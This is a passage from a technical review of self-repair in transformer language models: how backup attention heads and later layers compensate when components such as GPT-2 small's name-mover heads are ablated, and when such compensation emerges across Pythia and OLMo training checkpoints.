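The two abilities may still share some mechanisms. A wrong number can cause an early head to write something misleading, and a later layer that corrects such mistakes might also react when the head's output is missing. This would fit the iterative inference hypothesis. To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck copied internal states from a run on the clean sequence into a run on the damaged one. In the first layer of the larger model, a state copied at a damaged position changed the prediction about 20 times as much as one copied at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and in the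 last layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. This shows that information from the text moves to that position, but not whether any component responds to the failure of another.

Garg and Beck also disrupted attention heads while the model was reading damaged sequences, by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy, averaged over layers, stayed close to normal. They did not measure how much the disrupted heads had contributed directly, so either passive redundancy or active compensation could explain the result. The average could also hide a single layer that the model can't do without. Dropout during training might also have made the model more tolerant of such disruption.

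In their last experiment, they trained the 10-layer model further on sequences in which half the numbers were zeros. Before this extra training, its accuracy fell to one half when 40% of the numbers were wrong. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were wrong, and the model remained almost perfect on clean sequences. Training on damaged sequences therefore made recovery much better, although the model could already recover without it. When 90% of the numbers were replaced during the extra training, accuracy on clean sequences dropped to 60%.

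## Are backup components reserves, or do they have ordinary work?

Models trained without dropout still repair themselves, so ordinary training must be able to produce backup heads. Training could favour these heads because they compensate when earlier heads fall short. They could also develop because they do other work, with self-repair as a by-product.

### Why training cannot build a pure reserve

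A pure reserve is a component that does nothing unless another one fails. Suppose the name movers contribute q to the output, where 1 is the right amount, and a backup head supplies a fraction b of whatever is missing. Then

output = q + (1 − q)·b

Gong and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head. When q is 1, the output is 1 for any value of b, so the gradient with respect to b is zero.

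The zero gradient matters for training as well as for detecting backups. If q is 1 on every training text, nothing strengthens b, and weight decay gradually removes any strength it started with. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.005%, b loses half its strength in about 14,000 steps and 99% within 100,000. A pure reserve therefore could not form or last.

Because training never includes an ablation, it would not produce a head whose only job is repair. A head that does ordinary work could still repair as a side effect, since it uses the same weights in every situation. For example, the weights that let a head copy names in some texts may also make it copy a name after another component is ablated.

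Defenders of designed repair can also reply that q varies from text to text. The squared error in the example is (1 − q)²(1 − b)², so the pressure to increase b is proportional to the average of (1 − q)². If q is 1 on 95% of the relevant texts and 0.5 on the rest, that average is 0.0125. If q is instead 0 on 1% of the texts and 1 on the rest, the average is 0.01. Common partial failures can therefore train a backup at least as strongly as rare total ones, even without the accidental breakages that the natural dropout conjecture proposes. Because the backup supplies a fraction of whatever is missing, it would also respond when researchers remove the name movers entirely.

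Intact models fail partially at the IOI task. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small's average margin between the names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. When the added sentence was about John instead, the margin was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%.

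However, a backup helps only if it still works when the name movers don't. GPT-2 small finds the right name partly by detecting which name is repeated, and the extra mention of Mary disrupts this signal, so any backup that relies on the same signal will go wrong too. An ablation is much easier to compensate for because it disables the name movers but leaves their input intact. Ordinary text can train backups only if the name movers sometimes fall short for reasons that don't affect the backups.

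### What the accounts predict for undamaged text

If backup heads are purely reserves, they would contribute nothing on any text. If they compensate for partial failures of the name movers, they should contribute most where the next word should be a name and the name movers contribute little. If they are just additional copying heads that respond to the same signal, their contributions should rise and fall with those of the name movers.

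A simple correlation over ordinary text could give the wrong answer, because both groups are probably inactive wherever no name is due. Suppose they make these contributions:

| Share of tokens | Situation | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no name due | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | name due, name movers strong | 3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | name due, name movers weak | 1 | 0.9 |

Here the backups partly make up for weak name movers. The correlation between the two is −1 among tokens where a name should come next but +0.33 over all tokens, so a fair test has to compare texts that require the same task.

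Gong and colleagues came close to running this test. In the intact model, they correlated the size of each head's output with the size of the name movers' outputs, then ranked the heads by the absolute value of the correlation. The ranking's *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. So even without an ablation, the backups' activity is usually more strongly correlated with the name movers' than other heads' activity is. But the ranking ignores the correlation's sign, so it doesn't show whether the backups become more or less active as the name movers become more active.

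### What the backup heads do in the intact model

At least two of the eight documented backups can't be reserves, because they can't respond to the name movers. The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, in layers 9 and 10. The backups L9H0 and L9H7 are also in layer 9, so they read the residual stream before any name mover has written to it. Their output is therefore the same whether or not the name movers are ablated.

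These heads are on the list because Wang and colleagues chose heads by the size of their direct effects after the ablation, whether or not their output had changed.

For the other six, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each head's contribution to the margin changed as they weakened the signal from L9H6 and L9H9. The table combines their slopes with Wang and colleagues' descriptions of what each head does in the intact model:

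| Backup head | What it copies in the intact model | Rise in contribution when the signal is gone |
|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | mainly the right name | cannot respond |
| L9H7 | follows the repeated name | cannot respond |
| L10H1 | mainly the right name | 0.004 (not significant) |
| L10H6 | mainly the right name | 0.012 (not significant) |
| L10H10 | mainly the right name | 0.018 |
| L11H9 | both names equally | 0.018 |
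| L10H2 | both names equally | 0.084 |
| L11H2 | mainly the repeated name | 0.127 |

The four heads that most resemble name movers respond little or not at all. Normally, the two with the largest responses copy both names or mainly the wrong one. Even their responses are small compared with that of the copy-suppressing head L10H7, whose contribution rises by 0.886.

At least one head, L10H6, gives a different result under complete removal. When Gong and colleagues set all three name movers' outputs to zero, its direct effect on the margin tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. The results may differ because Ahmad and colleagues' intervention removed less. They moved the signal towards its value in a sentence with the two names exchanged, which removes information about which name the name movers copied but could preserve a general signal that they have copied some name. L10H6 may respond to that general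 signal, which would fit the finding that most backups hardly react to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the right name's logit. Setting outputs to zero also disturbs the model more, which could account for some of the difference.

As a group, the backups are active in the intact model. On IOI sentences, their combined direct effect on the margin is 0.57. Gong and colleagues found that removing all eight lowers the margin by 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers does. They call the backups dormant, but removing dormant heads would not lower the margin. On average, the backups also direct 19% of their attention to the right name, compared with 3% for other heads.

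Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names on ordinary text, as well as on IOI sentences when given the name movers' input. The backups therefore seem to be working heads that do less of this job when earlier heads have already done it. This answers the training-signal argument, because ordinary text gives them a gradient. It doesn't show that the backups compensate for failures on ordinary text, which would require checking whether the name movers were weak on the same tokens.

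The connection that suppresses the backups also operates in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues showed from the weights alone that backups attend less to a name that a name mover has copied. For each name mover and each later head, they calculated how strongly the later head would attend to each of 141 names after the name mover had copied one of them. A name mover can therefore reduce the backups' attention to a name whenever it copies that name, so training on ordinary text could have shaped this connection.

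A backup head might use the connection to copy names that earlier heads did not copy. In the IOI example, the name movers copy "Mary", so the backup head would copy "John", keeping some probability on that name in case the name movers are wrong. Without the name movers, nothing would steer the backup head away from "Mary". This conjecture fits L10H2 and L11H2, the two most responsive backups in the table, better than the idea that they are dedicated reserves. It doesn't explain the heads that mainly copy the right name even when the name movers are intact.

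### How specific the takeover is

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, looks for heads that become more important once a particular set of heads is missing. For each of GPT-2 small's other 141 heads, they proceeded as follows:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the three name movers, then ablate the same head as well, and measure how much further the probabilities change.
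3. Subtract the change in step 1 from the additional change in step 2.

An idle backup scores high because its removal matters only in step 2. A head that is equally important in both situations scores zero.

Ranking heads by this score recovered the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for step 1 alone and 0.76 for step 2 alone. However, only four of the eight were among the top eight heads. The AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 when Gong and colleagues replaced the outputs with zeros, averages, outputs from other positions or random noise, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of ablation.

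This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating the name movers, choosing heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of its five members were documented backups. One of the other two, L11H6, also responded reliably in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. The method recovered this list with an AUC of 0.98.

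Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would produce the same response. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth in the network and in effect on the margin and the whole prediction. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Removing a group of induction heads gave 0.36, although it lowered the margin by 1.34, nearly five times as much as removing the name movers did. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

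The response doesn't come from the final normalisation either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their intact values throughout the model, the AUC rose to 0.98. Rescaling had been adding to the scores of unrelated heads, so removing it made the backups easier to distinguish from them.

The direct effects on the margin show how the model makes up for the missing name movers:

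| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin between the names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The backups gained 1.11, and the other 133 heads gained slightly more, 1.16. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, so some of their gain comes from reduced erasure. Even on the task where researchers discovered backup heads, the documented backups account for only about half of the recovery.

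The backups' contribution protects the prediction. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could change.

The backups also take over gradually, and the reply to the training-signal argument depends on this. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a single backup. The average drop rose almost evenly, from 0.047 at full strength to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. So the backups respond even to a 25% reduction, which is more likely to occur in ordinary text than a complete failure.

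These results make it hard to dismiss the takeover as a rescaling artefact, but they don't show that training selected for repair. L10H7 also responds to the name movers in a specific and gradual way, yet its usual function is copy suppression. Any head that reads the name movers' output can respond when they are removed, whatever the connection is for.

The method is also much worse at predicting repair for other groups of heads. Gong and colleagues removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and *duplicate-token heads*, which detect repeated tokens. They compared each remaining head's score with the damage from holding that head at its normal output. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12, ranging from 0.20 for name movers to 0.03 for duplicate-token heads, so the clear handover between name movers and backups may not be typical.

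### What evidence of selection would look like

To establish that training selected for repair, researchers would have to show that compensating for weak components lowered the training error and that gradient descent strengthened the response for this reason. They could start by testing the connection between name movers and backups. On undamaged text, they could hold the signal that a backup reads from the name movers at its average. The backup would keep copying names but stop adjusting to how strongly the name movers had copied them.

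If the loss then rose mainly where the name movers were weak, the adjustment would be useful as compensation. If it rose mainly where they were strong, the connection would be more useful for preventing overconfidence, and repair would look like a by-product. If the loss didn't change, the connection would have no measurable use in the finished model, though it might have had one earlier in training.

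Evidence that the response is useful now wouldn't show why it formed. The gradient for a batch of text is a sum over its tokens, so researchers could use saved checkpoints to find which tokens strengthened the connection. If training selected for compensation, most of the strengthening should come from tokens where the correct prediction was a name and the name movers didn't promote it strongly enough.

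Researchers could also train several copies of a model, switching off one chosen head at a different rate in each, and measure repair in the finished models. If training selects for repair, repair should be stronger in the copies where the head failed more often, and mainly for that head. Existing dropout experiments can't test this because they disturb heads or layers throughout the model. A positive result would show only that training *can* select for repair. Researchers would still need to measure whether heads fail often enough on ordinary text for this to happen.

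If training selects for backups, the best ones should appear where failures are both common and harmful. If backups are a by-product, they should appear wherever several heads happen to share an ability, regardless of how common or harmful failures are there. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that previous-token and induction heads go unrepaired seems to count against selection, because models rely on these heads across many kinds of text. But if those heads almost never fail, training would not select for backups to them, so researchers would need to know how often each head fails as well as how much harm its failure does.

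## When self-repair appears during training

The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers could ablate the same components in each copy to find out whether self-repair appears together with the heads involved or only after some of them have failed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected timing |
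|---|---|
| Error correction | Repair appears as soon as heads in different layers can do the same task. |
| Calibration | Suppressing heads form after copying has made some predictions too strong, and repair through weaker suppression appears with them. |
| Natural dropout | Repair grows after heads have repeatedly lost their function, and the heads that respond to an ablation are the ones that take over. |
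| Imprecise balance | Repair appears as soon as components overshoot, then fades under weight decay. |
| Final normalisation | Repair appears as soon as heads contribute enough to change the length of the residual stream. |

A reserve can form at the same time as the head it backs up. In the earlier model of a reserve, the name movers contribute q and the backup supplies a fraction b of whatever is missing. With a squared error and small training steps, gradient descent keeps (1 − q)² − (1 − b)² constant. If q and b both start at zero, they grow together towards 1, and the backup becomes a nearly complete replacement even though nothing has failed. If q has already reached 0.5 when b starts to grow, b ends at only 0.13.

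Training pressure to build a backup is greatest while the name mover heads are still weak. A backup that serves no other function should therefore form early and then fade under weight decay. Repair that is a by-product of other functions could also appear early, so telling the two apart requires measuring how long the repair lasts.

### When copying and suppressing heads form

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, and each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they identified the components that matter for the IOI task at each checkpoint and scored how strongly the heads behaved like name movers or copy suppressors.

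Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 steps, just before or while the models learned the task. Copy-suppressing heads formed over the same period, but with varying speed and strength. In Pythia, these heads help with the task by lowering the logit of the wrong name.

The exact timing depends partly on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The ability to do the IOI task appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with several heads learning where to attend. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a later checkpoint into the one just before the ability appeared, the earlier model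 gained much of the later one's ability. Two heads could form in a particular order by chance in a single run, so evidence about order has to come from several runs.

### Copying comes before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin studied the order in which copying and suppression develop, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three predicted the repeated name in the IOI sentences more often than the correct one. Accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 0.317 in the smallest model, 0.293 in the middle one and 0.363 in the largest, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in the two smaller models and step 1,000 in the largest, and later rose to nearly 1.

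The smallest model kept improving at predicting ordinary text during this period, and its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in accuracy in all nine additional runs of this model they examined, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7% across these runs.

To find the cause, the researchers selected heads that seemed to push the model towards the repeated name, 21 of the 144 in the smallest model. On separate sentences, they replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over sentences in which no name repeats. This improved the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.80 logits in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. They then changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, substituting another name.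 This shifted the model's output towards the substituted name, which shows that the heads were copying.

Next, they looked for the head whose replacement did the most harm in each finished model, and followed it back through training. In the smallest model, this head developed as follows:

| Training step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Head's output in the direction of that name's logit |
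|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 93% | −6.22 |

The head did almost nothing when accuracy was lowest and became active as accuracy recovered. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed the same order. At step 1,500, both were more likely to predict the repeated name, and replacing the head that would later suppress that name had almost no effect.

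Dahiya and Blondin also put the suppressing head's final weights into the model from the low point, changing nothing else. In the smallest model, this raised the margin from −0.75 to +0.85 logits, which is 35% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The same change produced 68% of the improvement in the middle model and 40.5% in the largest. Transplanting a set of eight randomly chosen heads produced at most 11%. The early head was not just a weak version of the later one, since multiplying its output by 16 left accuracy below one half in the two models where they tried it.

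The transplanted head read from the early model's own residual stream, which already contained much of the information the head needed. But the early model lacked a head with the right weights to use it.

The calibration account predicts this order, but the experiments don't show that overconfidence caused it. At the low point, the smallest model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the right name. The loss gradient on the repeated name's logit was therefore about 0.024, so these sentences put little pressure on the model to suppress the name. If overconfidence led to the suppressing head, it probably did so on text where copying produced much stronger predictions. The order could also arise because the head's attention pattern takes longer to learn.

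The mix of training examples can be enough to produce the dip. Dahiya and Blondin showed this with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of three symbols. In 90–98% of examples, the answer was the last symbol, so x, y, z led to z. In the others, the first symbol appeared again at the end and the answer was the middle one, so a, b, a led to b. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point. In nine of them, changing the repeated symbol helped the model answer correctly at first but hurt it later. Here, "copying" describes only the model's behaviour, because the researchers did not identify the heads responsible.

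They don't settle why models trained on natural text learn copying first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest changing the data or interfering with copying during training to see how suppression develops. Two small models they trained on ordinary web text learned the harmful preference but never developed a strong preference for the right name.

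The study measures suppression, not self-repair. To show self-repair, the researchers would have to ablate the copying heads and check whether the suppressing head then suppresses the name less. If the head responds to the repeated name in the text rather than to the copying heads' prediction of it, it could keep suppressing the name after the ablation. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a sentence without repetition reduced the head's attention to the second mention from 93% to 68%, so the head depends partly on information about repetition. The experiment doesn't show how much of this influence passes through the copying heads.

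### Heads that lose their function during training

Heads can also lose a function during training, as the natural dropout conjecture requires. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main *successor head*, which continues ordered sequences such as days of the week, lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer acquired it. Performance on the tasks remained stable, and the researchers think it "plausible" that self-repair contributes to this, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

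During training, one attention head can take over another's function without self-repair, because weight updates can strengthen other heads after one loses its function. The new head may even learn the function first, leaving the old one with no error to reduce. If a layer-4 head stops copying names during training, for example, researchers could look for self-repair by ablating it at the last checkpoint before it stops. If the heads that respond immediately to the ablation are the same ones that later take over, self-repair may have helped keep performance stable.

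*Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of how Pythia models learn to handle words with several meanings, reports a change that self-repair can't explain. In layer 3 of the 14-million-parameter model, ablating one head hurt performance early in training, while ablating another hurt it later. Heads in the same layer can't compensate for each other within a single forward pass, so weight updates must have produced the change.

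Lasting changes of this kind are also too rare to train a quiet backup. The layer-4 head in Pythia-160M copied names for about 12,000 steps and then lost this function once. Randomly dropping the head in one step out of ten would have disabled it about 1,200 times in that period. Short failures might be more common, but checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would miss most of them.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the set of components used for a task tended to change less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found less self-repair in larger Pythia models. Both results fit the natural dropout conjecture, since components that fail less often would need less backup, but model size affects many other things too.

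### Compensation measured across checkpoints

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) come closest to measuring directly when self-repair appears, in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. They trained six-layer transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence, with ten random seeds for each. In one kind, a hidden variable influenced every segment, so the model could infer it from several places, while in the other the segments shared no such variable. Every 200 steps, they ablated each head and recorded the largest resulting increase in a later layer's support for the correct token.

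In models trained on data with the shared variable, the compensation score rose at about the same time as induction heads formed. The score stayed near zero in models trained on data without it, although the architecture and training settings were the same. The settings included weight decay but listed no dropout. When the researchers ablated whole layers, the difference between the two kinds of data was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

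The head-level result fits the error-correction account, because compensation appeared as the models learned to combine several pieces of evidence for the same answer. It also suggests that residual connections alone don't produce compensation. But models that can't infer a shared variable may have heads that contribute little to the correct token, which leaves little to compensate for. Rohweder and colleagues didn't divide their score by the direct effect that each ablation removed, so they can't rule this out. Their score also leaves out decreases in other layers and doesn't distinguish active compensation from released erasure.

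One mathematical argument for why redundant evidence should lead to compensation reaches too strong a conclusion. It assumes that a head's output averages about zero once the hidden variable and the other components' outputs are known, so removing the head shouldn't weaken the prediction on average. In real models, ablating a useful head or layer usually does weaken the prediction, even when later components compensate.

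Rohweder and colleagues also examined checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. To save computing time, they measured only how each layer responded to the removal of the layer just before it. Compensation appeared very early in training in the deeper layers, but by the end it was concentrated in the middle ones, so at least some of the final compensation must have developed later. Since the measurement covers only neighbouring layers, it may largely reflect the opposition between them that Patrawala and colleagues found in several model families.

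Evidence that later layers learn to counteract disturbances also comes from work on compression. Developers often store a trained model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and the rounding introduces small errors in every layer. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, compared such a model with the original on the same text. If Δh is the error in the residual stream when it reaches a layer, and Δu is the difference in what that layer adds, the squared length of the error changes by

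‖Δu‖² + 2Δh·Δu

The second term is negative when the layer's new error points against the one it inherited. In the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, this term cancelled about half of the growth from the first term, but almost none in a randomly initialised copy. Checkpoints of another model, OLMo3-7B, show that this cancelling develops during pretraining. When Chen and colleagues removed the cancelling in layers 17 to 48 of Qwen3-32B, the final error relative to the length of the stream almost tripled.

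The model was never exposed to rounding errors during training, so it learned to counteract them as a side effect of something else. In terms of the two-layer model, d starts near zero and becomes negative during ordinary training. Either error correction or imprecise balance could explain this. But rounding errors are small and occur throughout the model, whereas an ablation removes one component completely. The experiment also measures the size of the error in the residual stream, not how much of the correct token's logit is recovered.

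### A measurement that public checkpoints permit

No published study appears to have tracked self-repair in its usual sense across checkpoints. Rushing and Nanda's method needs only a model's weights and some text, so researchers could apply it to every Pythia checkpoint:

1. Measure each head's direct effect on a fixed set of IOI sentences and ordinary text.
2. Ablate each head and calculate self-repair, once normally and once with the final normalisation held fixed.
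3. For each later head or neuron that responds, check whether it was lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model or contributing little.
4. Repeat the ablation while holding the responding components at their normal outputs, to see whether the damage increases.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on several training runs.

Pythia-160M has 144 heads, so ablating each one separately at all 154 checkpoints would take 22,176 ablations on the chosen texts for each run. At the earliest checkpoints, heads contribute almost nothing, so dividing repair by their direct effects would give unstable percentages. It would be better to report repair in logits and calculate percentages only for heads with large enough direct effects.

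The public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in the period when copying and suppression form, but Dahiya and Blondin have released a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 50 steps around this transition. In that model, a set of copying heads was measurably harmful by step 1,800, and a set of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. Repair should grow mainly as the suppressing heads develop if most of it comes from weaker suppression, but it could appear much earlier if it comes from heads that can do the same task.

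To find out when backup heads form, researchers could apply Gong and colleagues' method at each checkpoint. They would have to identify the name movers again each time, because heads change roles.

The weights alone could give a first indication of when self-repair appears, using less compute. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction an early unit writes in matches the directions a later unit reads. Across 81 later units in four models, this match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how strongly the later unit responded to the early one. Tracking the match across checkpoints could show when these connections form. Researchers would still need ablations to tell whether a new connection produces repair, because the match doesn't show whether the later unit opposes the early signal or reinforces it.
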